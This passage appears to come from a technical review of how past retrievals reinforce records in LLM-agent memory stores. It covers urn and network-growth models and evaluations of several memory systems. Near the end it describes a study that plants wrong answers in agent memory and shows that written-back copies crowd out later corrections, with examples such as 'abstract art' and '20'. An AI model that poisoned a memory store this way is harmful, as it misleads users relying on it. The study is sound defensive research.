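For *g* up to 1, reinforcement delays the more relevant record from taking the lead but does not prevent it. That record ends with a larger share than relevance alone would give it, because the bonus comes to favour it. Shares are random, as in Pólya's urn, only when the records are equally relevant. For *g* above 1, the early lead can become permanent. Pemantle reports the same possibility in economic models, where an inferior technology can end up with the whole market.

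The weight *w* also determines how many retrievals make up for a given gap in relevance. A record that is less relevant than another by *d* scores higher once its 1 + *count* is more than e^(*d*/*w*) times the other's. With *w* = 0.1, a record needs two retrievals to outscore an unused record that is more relevant by 0.1, and 20 to outscore an unused record that is more relevant by 0.3.

The crude rule in the museum example adds 0.02 to a record's score for every retrieval, so its selection weight grows as e^(0.02 × *count*/*T*). The sum of the average waits is then finite for every *T*, so a single record takes over however random the selection is. Capping the bonus prevents this because the waits stop shrinking. Even so, a maximum bonus of *b* multiplies a record's odds of selection by up to e^(*b*/*T*), which is about 20 when *b* = 0.3 and *T* = 0.1.

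### When the store keeps growing

Urn models with a fixed set of colours don't account for the new records an agent keeps writing. The closest model is preferential attachment, in which a network gains one member at a time and each new member links to existing ones in proportion to the links they already have. *Emergence of scaling in random networks* introduced it to explain why a few web pages have enormous numbers of links.

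Suppose that at each step a program writes one record and retrieves one, with probability proportional to 1 + *count*. After *t* steps there are *t* records and *t* past retrievals, so the total weight is 2*t*. A record of weight *k* gets the next retrieval with probability *k*/(2*t*), which gives an expected growth rate of

d*k*/d*t* = *k*/(2*t*)

Record *i* starts with weight 1 at step *i*, so its expected weight at step *t* is about

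*k* = (*t*/*i*)^(1/2)

At step 10,000, record 10 has a weight of about 32 and record 1,000 has a weight of about 3. Subtracting the starting weight gives about 31 retrievals for record 10 and about 2 for record 1,000.

Some of this difference arises because older records have been available for longer. If the program chose records uniformly at random, record *i* would collect about ln(*t*/*i*) retrievals, which is 6.9 for record 10 and 2.3 for record 1,000. Age alone therefore gives record 10 three times as many retrievals as record 1,000, and reinforcement raises the ratio to about 14. A log with only a threefold difference would not be evidence of reinforcement.

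The early records gain an advantage as a group, but none of them dominates the store. The first 100 records make up 1% of the store at step 10,000 and have about 10% of the weight. Record 10 has a 0.16% chance of receiving the next retrieval, and that chance keeps falling as new records arrive. *Existence of a persistent hub in the convex preferential attachment model* (2013) proves that one record becomes the permanent leader with probability 1, but a leader in a large store can have a very small share.

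These numbers are sensitive to the starting weight. Dorogovtsev's *Structure of Growing Networks* showed that the growth exponent depends on how attractive a node is before it has any links. If the weight were 10 + *count*, the exponent would fall from 1/2 to 1/11, and record 10 would have about 9 retrievals at step 10,000, not much more than the 7 expected from age alone. More retrievals per new record raise the exponent. With four retrievals per new record and a weight of 1 + *count*, the exponent is 4/5, and record 10 would have about 250 retrievals and record 1,000 about 5.

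Concentration is lower when a member's chance of gaining a new link depends less strongly on how many links it already has. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz found that when this chance is proportional to the link count raised to a power *g* below 1, the number of members with many links falls off much faster than the power law at *g* = 1.

### Better latecomers

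So far the records in the growing store have been equally good. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, gave each member a fixed quality *η*, which they called fitness, and made its chance of a new link proportional to *η* times its number of links. A member that joined at step *i* then grows as

(*t*/*i*)^(*η*/*C*)

where *C* depends on the range of fitness in the network. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *C* is 1.255. Fitter members have larger exponents, so a fitter latecomer always overtakes in the end.

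A fitter record can take a long time to overtake an earlier one. Suppose record 10 has a fitness of 0.3 and record 1,000 has a fitness of 0.9. The later record catches up at step 10,000, when both have a weight of about 5.2. If record 10 has a fitness of 0.6 instead, the later record catches up at step ten million. Few agents will write ten million records, so in practice the early record would keep its lead despite being clearly worse.

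The selection rule e^(score/*T*) relates these fitness values to relevance. When *w* = *T*, a record's fitness is the multiplier e^(relevance/*T*). With *T* = 0.1, a threefold advantage in fitness corresponds to a relevance gap of 0.11, and a 1.5-fold advantage to a gap of 0.04. Under these assumptions, reinforcement mostly protects early records from slightly better ones, and a much better record overtakes them sooner.

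Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) analysed the same model rigorously in *First to Market is not Everything* and found that who benefits depends on how fitness is distributed. If all members are equally fit, the earliest keep their lead. If fitness varies, fitter members usually gain links faster, as Bianconi and Barabási found. If members close to the maximum fitness are sufficiently rare, a constant fraction of all links keeps moving to ever fitter newcomers, so even a very fit early member loses its position.

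Borgs and colleagues also point out that the logarithm of a member's links reflects its quality, and suggest that this could help in designing ranking algorithms. In a memory store, this would require correcting for age. At step 10,000, ranking by raw counts would place the two records with a weight of 5.2 equally, but record 10 reached that weight while the store grew a thousandfold, and record 1,000 while it grew tenfold. Dividing the logarithm of each weight by the logarithm of that growth gives 0.24 and 0.72, which recovers the threefold difference in fitness.

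### Why a clock reset is weaker

Under a clock reset, no history of retrievals can build up. Suppose a program uses

score = relevance + 0.3 × 0.995^*hours*

where *hours* runs from the last access. An old record has a relevance of 0.55, and the program last retrieved it 24 hours ago. A better record has a relevance of 0.60.

| Record | Relevance | Hours since last access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
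| Old record | 0.55 | 24 | 0.82 |
| Better record, idle | 0.60 | 100 | 0.78 |
| Better record, just written | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 |

The old record outranks the better one if the better one has not been retrieved for 100 hours, but not if the better one is new. A new record starts with the full recency score, and no number of retrievals can give the old record a higher one. Under a logarithmic bonus for retrievals, a new record would start with no bonus.

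The reset can still create a feedback loop. If other queries keep the old record's idle time at 24 hours, the better record falls behind after about 65 idle hours. It then goes unretrieved, so its recency score keeps falling. However, the recency term contributes at most 0.3, so it cannot overturn a relevance lead above 0.3. A logarithmic bonus with *w* = 0.1, by contrast, passes 0.3 after 20 retrievals and keeps growing.

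The advantage also wears off. If the program retrieves neither record for another 104 hours, both recency scores and the difference between them shrink, and the better record ranks first again. A week without retrieving either record can therefore undo the effect of a clock reset, but it would not reduce a bonus based on a count that never fades.

### Surviving the gaps between retrievals

Reinforcing retention works differently, because a deleted record cannot catch up. Suppose queries retrieve a record at random moments, on average every two days, and the program deletes it when e^(−*t*/*S*) falls below 0.1, where *t* is the number of days since the last retrieval and *S* is the record's strength. The program therefore deletes the record after *S* ln 10 days without a retrieval, or about 2.3 days if *S* is one day.

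For random retrievals with an average gap of two days, the chance of a gap longer than *x* days is e^(−*x*/2). The chance of losing the record in any one gap is therefore

e^(−(*S* ln 10)/2) = 10^(−*S*/2)

If *S* stays at one day, the program deletes the record in each gap with probability 0.316. The record survives one gap with probability 0.684 and ten gaps with probability 0.684^10 ≈ 0.02. Since the risk never falls, the program eventually deletes the record with probability 1.

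Now suppose each retrieval adds one day to *S*. The first gap is as dangerous as before, but the later ones become safer. The probability that the program never deletes the record is the product of the survival probabilities for all the gaps:

(1 − 10^(−1/2)) × (1 − 10^(−1)) × (1 − 10^(−3/2)) × (1 − 10^(−2)) × …

= 0.684 × 0.900 × 0.968 × 0.990 × … ≈ 0.59

Reinforcement thus gives a record that would otherwise certainly be lost a 59% chance of lasting forever. The first gap accounts for about three quarters of the total risk, and a record that reaches its fourth retrieval has a 99.5% chance of never being lost. A few well-timed early queries could therefore determine whether a record is kept permanently, regardless of how useful it is later.

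Early records have no advantage in this calculation, because a record written in the second year faces the same gaps between retrievals as one written on the first day. They gain an advantage if a growing number of records compete for a fixed number of retrievals, so each is retrieved less often. If the average gap for later records is four days instead of two, their chance of permanent survival falls from 0.59 to 0.19. By then, the surviving early records have built up enough strength to tolerate longer gaps.

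Permanent survival also requires strength to grow fast enough. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, strength grows with the logarithm of the access count, so a record's risk of being forgotten between one retrieval and the next falls slowly. With the published settings, and assuming a natural logarithm, strength in hours and no confirmations, a record has some chance of surviving permanently only if its retrievals are less than about six hours apart on average. A record that the agent retrieved at random about once a day would eventually reach the "forgotten" state, even after thousands of retrievals.

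### What the models omit

In the urn model, every record competes for every draw. In a real store, the records that compete for retrieval differ between a question about the ticket page and one about the booking form. *A generalized Pólya's Urn with graph based interactions* (Benaïm, Benjamini and colleagues, 2012) studies a version in which items compete only in certain pairs. In one example, three companies each sell two products, and each pair of companies competes on one product. At each step, every pair receives one ball, which goes to one of the two companies with probability proportional to its current total.

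With *g* = 1, two companies alone would end with random shares, but three companies competing in pairs end with exactly a third each, whatever happened early on. If their totals are 60, 20 and 20, the leader wins on average 0.75 of a ball from each of its two contests, or 1.5 in all, so its total grows by 2.5%. Each smaller company wins on average 0.25 from its contest with the leader and 0.5 from its contest with the other small company, so its total grows by 3.75%. The smaller companies catch up because they compete partly with each other.

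*A generalized Pólya's Urn with graph based interactions* (Chen and Lucas, 2013) extended the result for *g* = 1. Unless the competitors split into two groups of equal size, with competition only between the groups, the final shares depend on who competes with whom and not on luck. If the same held for memory, varied queries would remove much of the effect of early luck, which persists in a single urn.

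But varied queries can also favour one record heavily. Benaïm and colleagues analysed a star-shaped pattern, in which one central item competes separately with each of the others. In a memory store, the central item would be a broadly worded record that matches every query, and the others would be specialised records that each match only one kind. With four specialised records and no reinforcement, the broad record would receive half of all retrievals. With *g* = 0.5 it would receive 80%, and with *g* = 1 its share would approach 100%. For *g* up to 1, the order in which the records were added doesn't change the result, so an investigator could easily mistake the effect of breadth for the effect of age. For *g* above 1, the outcome again depends on chance, and either the broad record or the specialised ones can end up with all the retrievals.

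Hard cut-offs are the other major omission. Choosing with probability e^(score/*T*) gives every record some chance at every step, but top-*k* retrieval gives none to a record below rank *k*. Suppose two records compete for one place, *w* is 0.1, and their relevance differs by at most 0.2 for any query. Once one record's 1 + *count* is more than e^(0.2/0.1) = 7.4 times the other's, the other can never be retrieved. This is true from the start for a record that arrives after its rival's seventh retrieval, even if it matches every query better. In the smooth model, that record could recover whenever *g* is 1 or less, so the model understates lock-in in programs with strict cut-offs.

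In other models, a cut-off strengthens reinforcement. Pemantle describes an urn from which someone draws three balls, replacing each, and then adds a ball of the majority colour. A colour with a 60% share is added about 65% of the time. One colour's share always approaches 100%, instead of settling at a random value as in Pólya's urn.

The final ranking step also matters. In *Preferential attachment with choice* (2014), each newcomer to a network picks several candidates in proportion to their popularity and links to the most popular. With more than two candidates, the links condense, meaning that a tiny fraction of members holds a lasting share of them. In *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitnesses* (2018), the newcomer links to the fittest candidate instead. Links still condense if there are more than two candidates on average, but no member leads permanently.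 A program that shortlists memories by popularity and then ranks them by relevance might likewise concentrate retrievals on a few memories without having a permanent favourite.

The basic urn also adds no balls of the colour that was not drawn, whereas a program may sometimes retrieve a neglected record, by design or by accident. Friedman's urn adds some balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number of the other. Each colour's share then converges to a half, even if the urn adds them in a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But with a ratio of 9 to 1, Pemantle's formulas imply that the imbalance halves only when the number of draws grows 32-fold. With 1,000 to 1, halving it would take more draws than any agent could make. A small amount of exploration can therefore leave an early lead almost unchanged in practice, even though the lead would eventually disappear.

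Finally, concentration in these models comes from reinforcement, but in real data it can have other causes. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* counted how often agents visited each state of their environment and found substantial concentration even in agents that moved at random. Policies driven by a language model produced heavier tails, some of them compatible with a power law that has an upper cut-off, although the paper notes that different distributions can look alike in finite samples. An uneven log is therefore not enough to estimate *g* or to show that it is above zero. Doing either requires an experiment that varies the effect of past retrievals while keeping the queries and records the same.

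## Experiments in which past retrievals change what is ranked or kept

Several groups have changed how past retrievals affect ranking or deletion, then measured whether the agent found more evidence or gave better answers. Most of them used LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long synthetic conversations between two speakers. They total 5,882 turns, and each has 100 to 260 questions about things said anywhere in it. Many studies leave out one of the five question categories, which reduces the number of questions from almost 2,000 to 1,540.

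### Ranking by a weight that retrieval restores

In NMAFC, retrieving a fact restores its weight. Edogun and colleagues tried the simplest form of reinforcement by adding this weight to the ranking score. Answer reachability, which seems to mean the share of questions whose answer was among the retrieved facts, fell by 5.3 points, so the default ranking ignores the weight.

Even a small bonus can change this ranking. When NMAFC merges its ranked lists, a fact in position *r* of a list gains 1/(60 + *r*) points. First place therefore adds 0.0164 points and second place 0.0161, so a bonus of 0.003 can lift a fact by more than ten places. Edogun and colleagues do not report the size of the bonus they tried. They also do not report the number of questions or a significance test for this result, although they report both for the other three mechanisms they rejected. At the rate of disagreement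 in their main comparison, they would need about 340 questions to distinguish a 5.3-point difference from chance.

It is also doubtful that the test measured reinforcement. It used finished stores, and the benchmark runs do not record retrievals. Unless the program retrieved facts while building the stores, the weights reflected only each fact's type and age. An ordinary fact loses 90% of its weight in 46 turns, and the average LoCoMo conversation lasts 588 turns. The bonus would then have favoured permanent facts about the user and facts from the last 8% of an average conversation, whatever the question was. If so, the loss is evidence against ranking by recency on this benchmark, but it does not show whether favouring frequently retrieved facts would help.

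### Penalising frequent retrieval

Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, tested the opposite of reinforcement. Their add-on, AMIE, lowers the rank of records that earlier queries retrieved. It multiplies a record's relevance score by

1 − *λ* × *n*/(*n* + *κ*)

where *n* is the number of penalties the record has received, *λ* sets the largest possible reduction and *κ* sets how quickly the penalty grows. In the detailed experiments *λ* was 0.5 and *κ* was 3. Three penalties then multiply the score by 0.75 and nine by 0.625, and no number of penalties can halve it. A record with a relevance of 0.90 and nine penalties scores 0.56, so it ranks below an unpenalised record with a relevance of 0.60.

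The idea behind AMIE is that a record retrieved for many different queries is often a vague or superficially similar one that takes the place of something more specific. In the simplest version, every retrieval counts as a penalty. In another, a language model reads the query and the retrieved records and penalises only those it classifies as irrelevant. The researchers trained this model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, which they had told not to penalise a record when its relevance was unclear.

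They attached AMIE to BM25, a standard method that matches words, and to four agent memory systems. Besides LoCoMo, they used GroupMem, which has 745 questions about 120,000 workplace messages. The table shows how many points each system's score changed when AMIE was added. LoCoMo is scored by F1, which rewards word overlap with a reference answer, and GroupMem by accuracy.

| System | LoCoMo, every retrieval penalised | LoCoMo, trained model chooses | GroupMem, every retrieval penalised | GroupMem, trained model chooses |
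|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.54 | +1.31 | −1.07 | +1.64 |
| Mem0 | +2.87 | +2.46 | −0.48 | +1.35 |
| MemoryOS | +0.50 | +0.70 | −1.06 | +2.55 |
| A-MEM | +0.38 | +0.89 | +0.57 | +2.64 |
| Memory-R2 | +0.78 | +1.23 | +0.39 | +1.58 |

Penalising every retrieval helped all five systems on LoCoMo but hurt three of them on GroupMem. The trained model helped in every case, including on a third benchmark. GroupMem is a fairer test of that model than LoCoMo, because the model's training data came from LoCoMo. Many of these differences are small, and most have no confidence interval. On LoCoMo, the 95% interval for the gain from penalising every retrieval is 1.95 to 3.80 points for Mem0, but the interval for MemoryOS includes zero.

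Hu and colleagues did not measure how often GroupMem questions need the same messages again, so they cannot say why the simple rule failed there. Their LoCoMo results suggest a reason. They replayed 1,527 questions with BM25 and grouped them by how often the correct evidence had been retrieved for earlier questions. The table covers the 91% of questions whose top ten turns included at least four already retrieved for earlier questions. Recall is the share of the correct evidence that appears in the top ten.

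| Earlier retrievals of the correct evidence | Questions | Change in recall from the penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 439 | +5.33 |
| 1–2 | 559 | +2.00 |
| 3–9 | 345 | −2.89 |
| 10 or more | 46 | −4.16 |

The penalty makes neglected evidence easier to find, but it also hides evidence that is needed repeatedly. A rule that rewards retrieval would presumably do the reverse. Which is better depends on how often an agent needs the same records again, so it may differ between a benchmark with varied questions and an assistant that does similar work every day.

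A retrieval history also works better for questions similar to those that produced it. Hu and colleagues built up penalties using one category of LoCoMo question and applied them to later questions. Recall was 2.16 points higher when the later questions came from the same category than when they came from a different one. A history might therefore become less useful when an agent's work changes. Letting old penalties fade gave better recall than keeping them forever, as long as they did not fade too quickly.

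### Reversing the penalty

One control in this study is the closest test here of promotion by access count. In the BM25 replay, lowering a record's score for each past retrieval raised recall from 51.94% to 53.41%. The gain disappeared when the researchers instead raised the score for each past retrieval, with the bonus scaled to change scores by the same average amount. It also disappeared when they shuffled the penalties among the records, so it depended on penalising the frequently retrieved ones in particular.

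Losing a 1.5-point gain does not establish that promotion is harmful. A further experiment gives a better idea of the possible damage. Before each question, the researchers gave an artificial retrieval history only to the correct evidence in the top ten, so the penalty lowered only that evidence's scores.

This result also applies to promotion, because a ranking depends only on how scores compare. Multiplying one record's score by 0.875 produces the same order as raising every other record's score by 14%. The third column of the table gives this equivalent bonus.

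| Retrievals assigned to the correct evidence | Its score is multiplied by | Equivalent bonus for every other record | Change in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 14% | −6.17 |
| 4 | 0.714 | 40% | −15.40 |
| 32 | 0.543 | 84% | −29.86 |

With the largest bonus, recall falls from 52% to 22%. A new record with no retrievals would be in a similar position in a store that rewards retrieval. Its disadvantage would usually be smaller than in this experiment, because only some of its competitors would have earned a bonus. But Mem0's Memory Decay allows a larger, fivefold difference between just-retrieved and long-idle memories, although it also favours new memories.

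The experiment leaves out the feedback from ranking to later retrieval counts. AMIE counts the records that the original system would have returned, before penalties change their order, so a record collects penalties at the same rate however far it falls in the ranking. If the reversed version used the same counts, promoting a record did not add to its later retrieval count. The control can measure how a given retrieval history affects the next ranking, but not whether an early lead grows.

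### The case for rewarding useful retrievals

Some designs reward a record only when it appears to have helped, which is a better reason to promote it than retrieval alone. In Anand and colleagues' MEMOIR system, a record earns more credit when a larger share of its words appears in the agent's answer, and less when it ranked lower. Credit accumulates to a maximum of 1 and never decreases. At the maximum, it roughly doubles the part of the record's score that comes from similarity.

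The system also adds an exploration bonus for records with few past retrievals:

bonus = 0.05 × √(ln(1 + *t*)/(1 + *n*))

where *t* is the number of queries so far and *n* is the number of times the program has retrieved the record. After 100 queries, the bonus is 0.11 for a record with no retrievals and 0.03 for a record with ten.

Anand and colleagues tested this on 1,905 LoCoMo questions, using recall in the top five results.

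| Version | Change in recall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only | +0.42 | −0.12 to +0.96 |
| Credit and exploration bonus | +1.13 | +0.21 to +2.05 |
| The same, with credit only for confident answers | +1.50 | +0.41 to +2.59 |
| The same, with credit based on the reference answers | +1.84 | +0.52 to +3.16 |

The baseline, with neither credit nor bonus, scored 58.82%. The gain was much larger on questions that require combining several memories, where the version that credits only confident answers improved by 7.17 points.

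Credit without exploration had no clear benefit, which fits the concern that a system can keep crediting whatever it already retrieves. But the researchers did not directly test the 0.71-point difference between the first two versions, and their main comparison has no version with the bonus alone. Since the bonus shrinks with every retrieval, it works as a mild penalty on frequent retrieval, much like AMIE, and could explain some of the gain. It cannot easily explain all of the gain, because recall kept rising as the credit became more accurate while the bonus formula stayed the same.

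Anand and colleagues also argue against letting credit fade, because a memory that goes unused for ten sessions may still supply the missing link for a later question. In their study, adding a decay with age lowered recall by only 0.28 points overall, but by 5.92 points on questions that combine several memories. This is a good reason to protect old records, but without decay an early record can also keep its credit after it stops being useful.

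They use a separate check to handle outdated facts. When a newer record contradicts an older one, a panel of language-model judges can retire the older record, and the newer one then receives at least half of the older record's credit. Without this transfer, a correction would have to compete without any history. In a preliminary test, the check prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated facts. It would not affect an old aim that no later record contradicts.

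Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, strengthen the links between records instead of the records themselves. Their system, REALM, stores memories as a network in which each link has a weight of at most 1. After each question, a language model examines the memories that the search returned and decides which links to add, strengthen or weaken. To strengthen a link of weight *w* with confidence *c*, the program changes the weight to

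*w* + *c*(1 − *w*)

so a link of 0.5 rises to 0.8 when the confidence is 0.6. Later searches follow the links, and the weight of the link that led to a memory contributes to that memory's score.

Updating the links raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 73.96% to 75.97%. The gain was 4.97 points on questions that combine several memories and 0.48 points on questions that need only one. One would expect this difference if the links help the program find memories that belong together.

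The gain of 2.01 points is 31 more correct answers out of 1,540. The largest gain in any category, 5.21 points, is five answers out of 96. Edogun and colleagues calculated that their paired comparison on 1,539 LoCoMo questions could detect differences of about 2.5 points. Two versions of REALM probably disagree on fewer questions than the two systems in that comparison, which would make a smaller difference detectable. Even so, the 2.01-point gain is close to the smallest this benchmark can distinguish from chance.

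Song and colleagues also report a gain of 2.13 points on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions. Anand and colleagues point out that the usual procedure builds a fresh store for each question, so nothing learned from one retrieval can affect another. The gain is evidence that updating links helps only if several questions shared a store.

Song and colleagues shuffled the LoCoMo questions several times to check whether their result depended on the order, and accuracy barely changed. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from one favorable order, but early queries could still have a lasting effect on the network. Different orders could strengthen different links and still produce similar accuracy. Detecting this would require comparing the networks that each order produces.

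The links also have limited influence on this benchmark, because the search found 84.87% of the LoCoMo evidence among its starting records, before it followed any link. REALM is a reasonable argument for learning from retrieval, but not for rewarding every retrieval, because its model can weaken links as well as strengthen them and takes into account how the retrieved memories relate to the question.

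### Letting failures lower a record's rank

The self-correcting loop in *When to Forget* relies on a score called Memory Worth:

worth = successes/(successes + failures)

The program counts only the episodes in which it retrieved the memory. A memory that has no history starts with a worth of 0.5.

If a poor memory's first three retrievals all happen to be in successful episodes, its worth is 1. If the agent then succeeds in 45 of the next 100 episodes that use the memory, its worth falls to 48/103 = 0.47, while an access count would rise from 3 to 103. Frequent retrieval corrects the worth faster because each retrieval adds evidence. The worth of a good memory that has bad luck at the start takes longer to correct, because the program retrieves that memory less often.

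The paper's simulation has 100 memories, each with a fixed usefulness between 0 and 1. Each episode retrieves eight of them, and the probability of success is their average usefulness plus noise. In the version with feedback, memories with higher worth are more likely to be retrieved. After 10,000 episodes, the rank correlation between worth and true usefulness was between 0.895 and 0.899 in that version, compared with 0.890 when retrieval was random. Choosing memories at random 5% or 10% of the time in the feedback version made almost no difference.

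This result is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems, because the feedback was probably very mild. Success depends on the average of eight memories, so one memory has little effect on it. A perfectly useful memory would have a worth of only about 0.56, and a useless one about 0.44. The simulation chose memories with a softmax, the same kind of rule as e^(score/*T*), at a temperature of 3. If it used the worth scores directly and divided them by 3, the best memory was eventually only about 4% more likely to be chosen than the worst. If it multiplied them by 3 instead, the difference was about 45%. In either case, retrieval had little tendency to concentrate on a few memories. The study also doesn't report how evenly the program spread its retrievals, only how accurate the scores were.

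The method fails for memories that the program always retrieves together. In another simulation, one memory had a usefulness of 0.90 and another had 0.05. When they always appeared together, every success and failure counted equally for both, and both ended with a worth of about 0.49. Their scores separated clearly only when the useful memory appeared without the other in at least 30% of episodes, a threshold that would differ in other settings.

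An aim could benefit from this like the useless companion. In the museum's store, every query retrieved record A, the aim about page speed. If record C's advice about images led to a success, A would share the credit. An outdated aim might also cause no failures, because the agent could complete every task it set itself even if nobody wanted the work any more.

Failures can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. In a third simulation, 30 specialist memories had a usefulness of 0.85, but the agent retrieved them only for hard tasks, which had a base success rate of 28%. The other memories also helped with easy tasks, which had a base rate of 78%. The specialists got low scores because their tasks were hard. The correlation between worth and usefulness fell to −0.33, so a ranking based on overall success rates would have favoured less useful memories. Calculating the scores from the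 hard tasks alone raised the correlation to 0.14, still far below the original 0.89.

The paper's last experiment is the only one in this group that deliberately follows an early record after it becomes wrong. It uses 20 real sentences and an embedding model, with

score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × worth

One sentence about Czechoslovakia gave correct answers in the first 100 episodes and wrong ones afterwards. Its early success did not protect it permanently. Its worth score fell from about 0.97 at episode 100 to below 0.40 near episode 300, and reached 0.17 by episode 3,000.

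However, a memory's score changes only when the program retrieves it. The outdated sentence's score was still falling at episode 3,000, so the program was still retrieving it. The program retrieved four sentences per query from a store of only 20, so a low score was not enough to keep the outdated one out.

The early success also gave the sentence a large temporary advantage. At a worth of 0.97, it would have scored 0.188 more than an equally similar new record with a worth of 0.5. The new record would have needed a similarity 0.31 higher to overtake it. Correction takes longer after a longer successful period, because the rule never reduces old counts. A record with 60 successes and no failures needs 90 failures in a row to reach 0.40, while a record with 1,000 successes needs 1,500. In the experiment, a program judged success by matching keywords, and the early period was short. An agent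 that had relied on a record for a year would take much longer to abandon it under the same rule.

### Deciding what to keep

A deletion rule can have lasting effects on behaviour, because agents tend to copy the examples they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied one agent that queries health records, one that plans a self-driving car's path and one that identifies network attacks. Each memory pairs a past task with the agent's output. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's new output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. This helps when the stored output was good, but makes the agent repeat mistakes when the stored output was bad.

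Xiong and colleagues' program deletes memories that recent queries have seldom retrieved and memories that led to poor results when the agent used them as examples. Combined with a rule for choosing which new experiences to save, these deletions improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over keeping everything. That figure does not isolate the effect of deleting seldom-retrieved memories. Much of the improvement could come from the saving rule, since an agent that answered questions about health records got 38.86% right when it saved only correct results and 13.04% when it saved everything.

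Because this rule uses recent retrievals, it favours early memories less than a lifetime count would. A memory that was popular in the first month loses its protection once queries stop retrieving it. New memories are still at risk, because one that no query has matched yet has the same retrieval frequency as one that nobody will ever need. Deleting memories based on past results may instead keep an old memory that produced good results after the tasks have changed.

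Other evidence suggests that deletion is risky even when the rule is meant to measure usefulness. Anand and colleagues tested two rules for deleting memories that seemed less useful than others. An independent language model judged that information was lost in 83.9% of 174 deletions under one rule and in 63.6% of 404 under the other. The researchers left both rules out of the main system. A store that used such rules would lose some records that were needed later, and the remaining records would then compete with fewer others for retrieval.

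### Why these tests could miss a slow takeover

LoCoMo is poorly suited to measuring an advantage for early records because the conversation is complete before the questions begin, so every turn is available from the first question. But in an agent's working store, a new record must compete with older ones that have already been retrieved. AMIE's artificial histories imitate that situation for individual questions, but they don't show how often it would arise.

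The tests are also short. AMIE was tested on about 150 questions per conversation, which may be too few for a small advantage to grow large or for a better record to catch up. In the earlier urn example with *g* = 1, a better record needed 225 retrievals to catch up with an older one that had a lead of 20.

Repeated retrieval on LoCoMo is not a sign of reinforcement either, because it also occurs with BM25, which ignores past retrievals. Hu and colleagues found that earlier questions had already retrieved about 74% of the turns in BM25's top ten. Most of this overlap comes from the small size of the stores. Drawing ten turns at random from a store of 588 for each of 154 questions would produce an overlap of about 65%.

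Average accuracy and recall can also hide a growing advantage for older records. A rule that favours them would score well if most questions concerned old events, and worse results on the few questions about recent events would barely change the average. To test for this advantage, researchers would need to have the program add records while it answers questions, then compare how often it retrieves records of different ages.

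## Experiments in which retrieved memories are written back as new ones

A record can also come to dominate without any change in its score if the agent keeps saving copies of it. Suppose the museum's agent retrieves record C, about compressing images, and then saves a note that compression helped again. The store now holds two records with nearly the same embedding, so a query that matches one will match the other. After six such notes, a search that returns five records may return only records about compression.

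Frequently retrieved memories can come to dominate a store even if the program doesn't reward retrieval. If the program picks at random among records that match a query equally well, and the agent saves a copy of the one picked, that record's original source becomes more likely to be picked again. This is Pólya's urn, with records as balls and their original sources as colours. Each copy also has a new creation date, so it counts as recent even in a system that measures age from when a record was written, and it remains in the store if the original is deleted.

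### Reading a claim or copying it

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested this route directly. They took 190 questions from four benchmarks (LoCoMo, LongMemEval, HotpotQA and BEAM) and planted a wrong answer to each in a memory store. Each wrong answer was the correct answer to another question, so some did not fit the question they were paired with. For example, the planted answer to a question about where a speaker called Caroline had moved from was "abstract art".

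The researchers tested each question with three different histories in four memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem. In the first history, the program only stored the planted record. In the second, it also retrieved the record six times without saving anything. In the third, it saved a new record repeating the planted answer after each of the six retrievals. The researchers then added the correct answer to every store, ran 30 more queries without saving anything, and had a language model answer the question.

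Their main measure, Echo Density, is the share of a retrieved list taken up by the planted record and its copies, with more weight on higher places:

density = (*w*₁*b*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

The record in place *r* has a weight *w* of 1/log₂(*r* + 1). Its *b* is 1 if it is the planted record or a descendant of it, and 0 otherwise. Its *s* is its cosine similarity to the planted record, with negative values set to zero. A list of exact copies would have a density of 1.

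| Measure | Stored once | Read six times | Written back six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Average density over the 30 later queries | 0.19–0.20 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Correct final answers | 98% | 98% | 64–68% |
| Final answers that repeated the planted one | 0% | 0% | 20–23% |

Reading made no difference, while write-back more than doubled the density and reduced the number of correct answers by about a third. Write-back also displaced the correction from some retrievals. The program retrieved the correction for every question without write-back, but for only 80% of questions in three systems and 69% in CoM when write-back was on.

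In one case, a user asked what their last name had been before they changed it. The store held both the right answer, Johnson, and the planted answer, "20". All five retrieved records came from the planted one, and the agent answered "20". In another case, the question was whether two bands were both from the United States. All five retrieved records gave the nonsensical answer "MiMA", but the agent correctly said yes, presumably because it knew the answer from its training.

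The density barely changed over the 30 later queries, going from 0.660 to 0.654 in three of the systems. This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because the program saved nothing during those queries. If its ranking depended only on the stored text, only the wording of the query could change the result. An agent in ordinary use would keep adding records, some of which might displace the copies.

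### How the test favoured the copies

The protocol forced every write-back, so the agent did not decide whether the planted answer was worth saving again. All four stores kept all six copies instead of merging them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not estimate how often this situation arises naturally.

Almost any similarity search would have ranked the copies first. Each copy contained the full question along with the planted answer, so it closely matched the query. In the published examples, the other records were fillers stating that they contained no answer to the question.

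The results look stronger than they are for two more reasons. After the correction, some stores included a notice that the old answer was out of date, and the density measure counted this notice as part of the old family. A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem also had the same density, to three decimal places, on each of the 30 later queries, apparently because they ranked these records in the same way. Their agreement is therefore closer to one result than to three independent ones.

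The experiment is therefore good evidence that copies can bury a correction once they exist. It doesn't show how often agents would create them.

### Is reading alone harmless?

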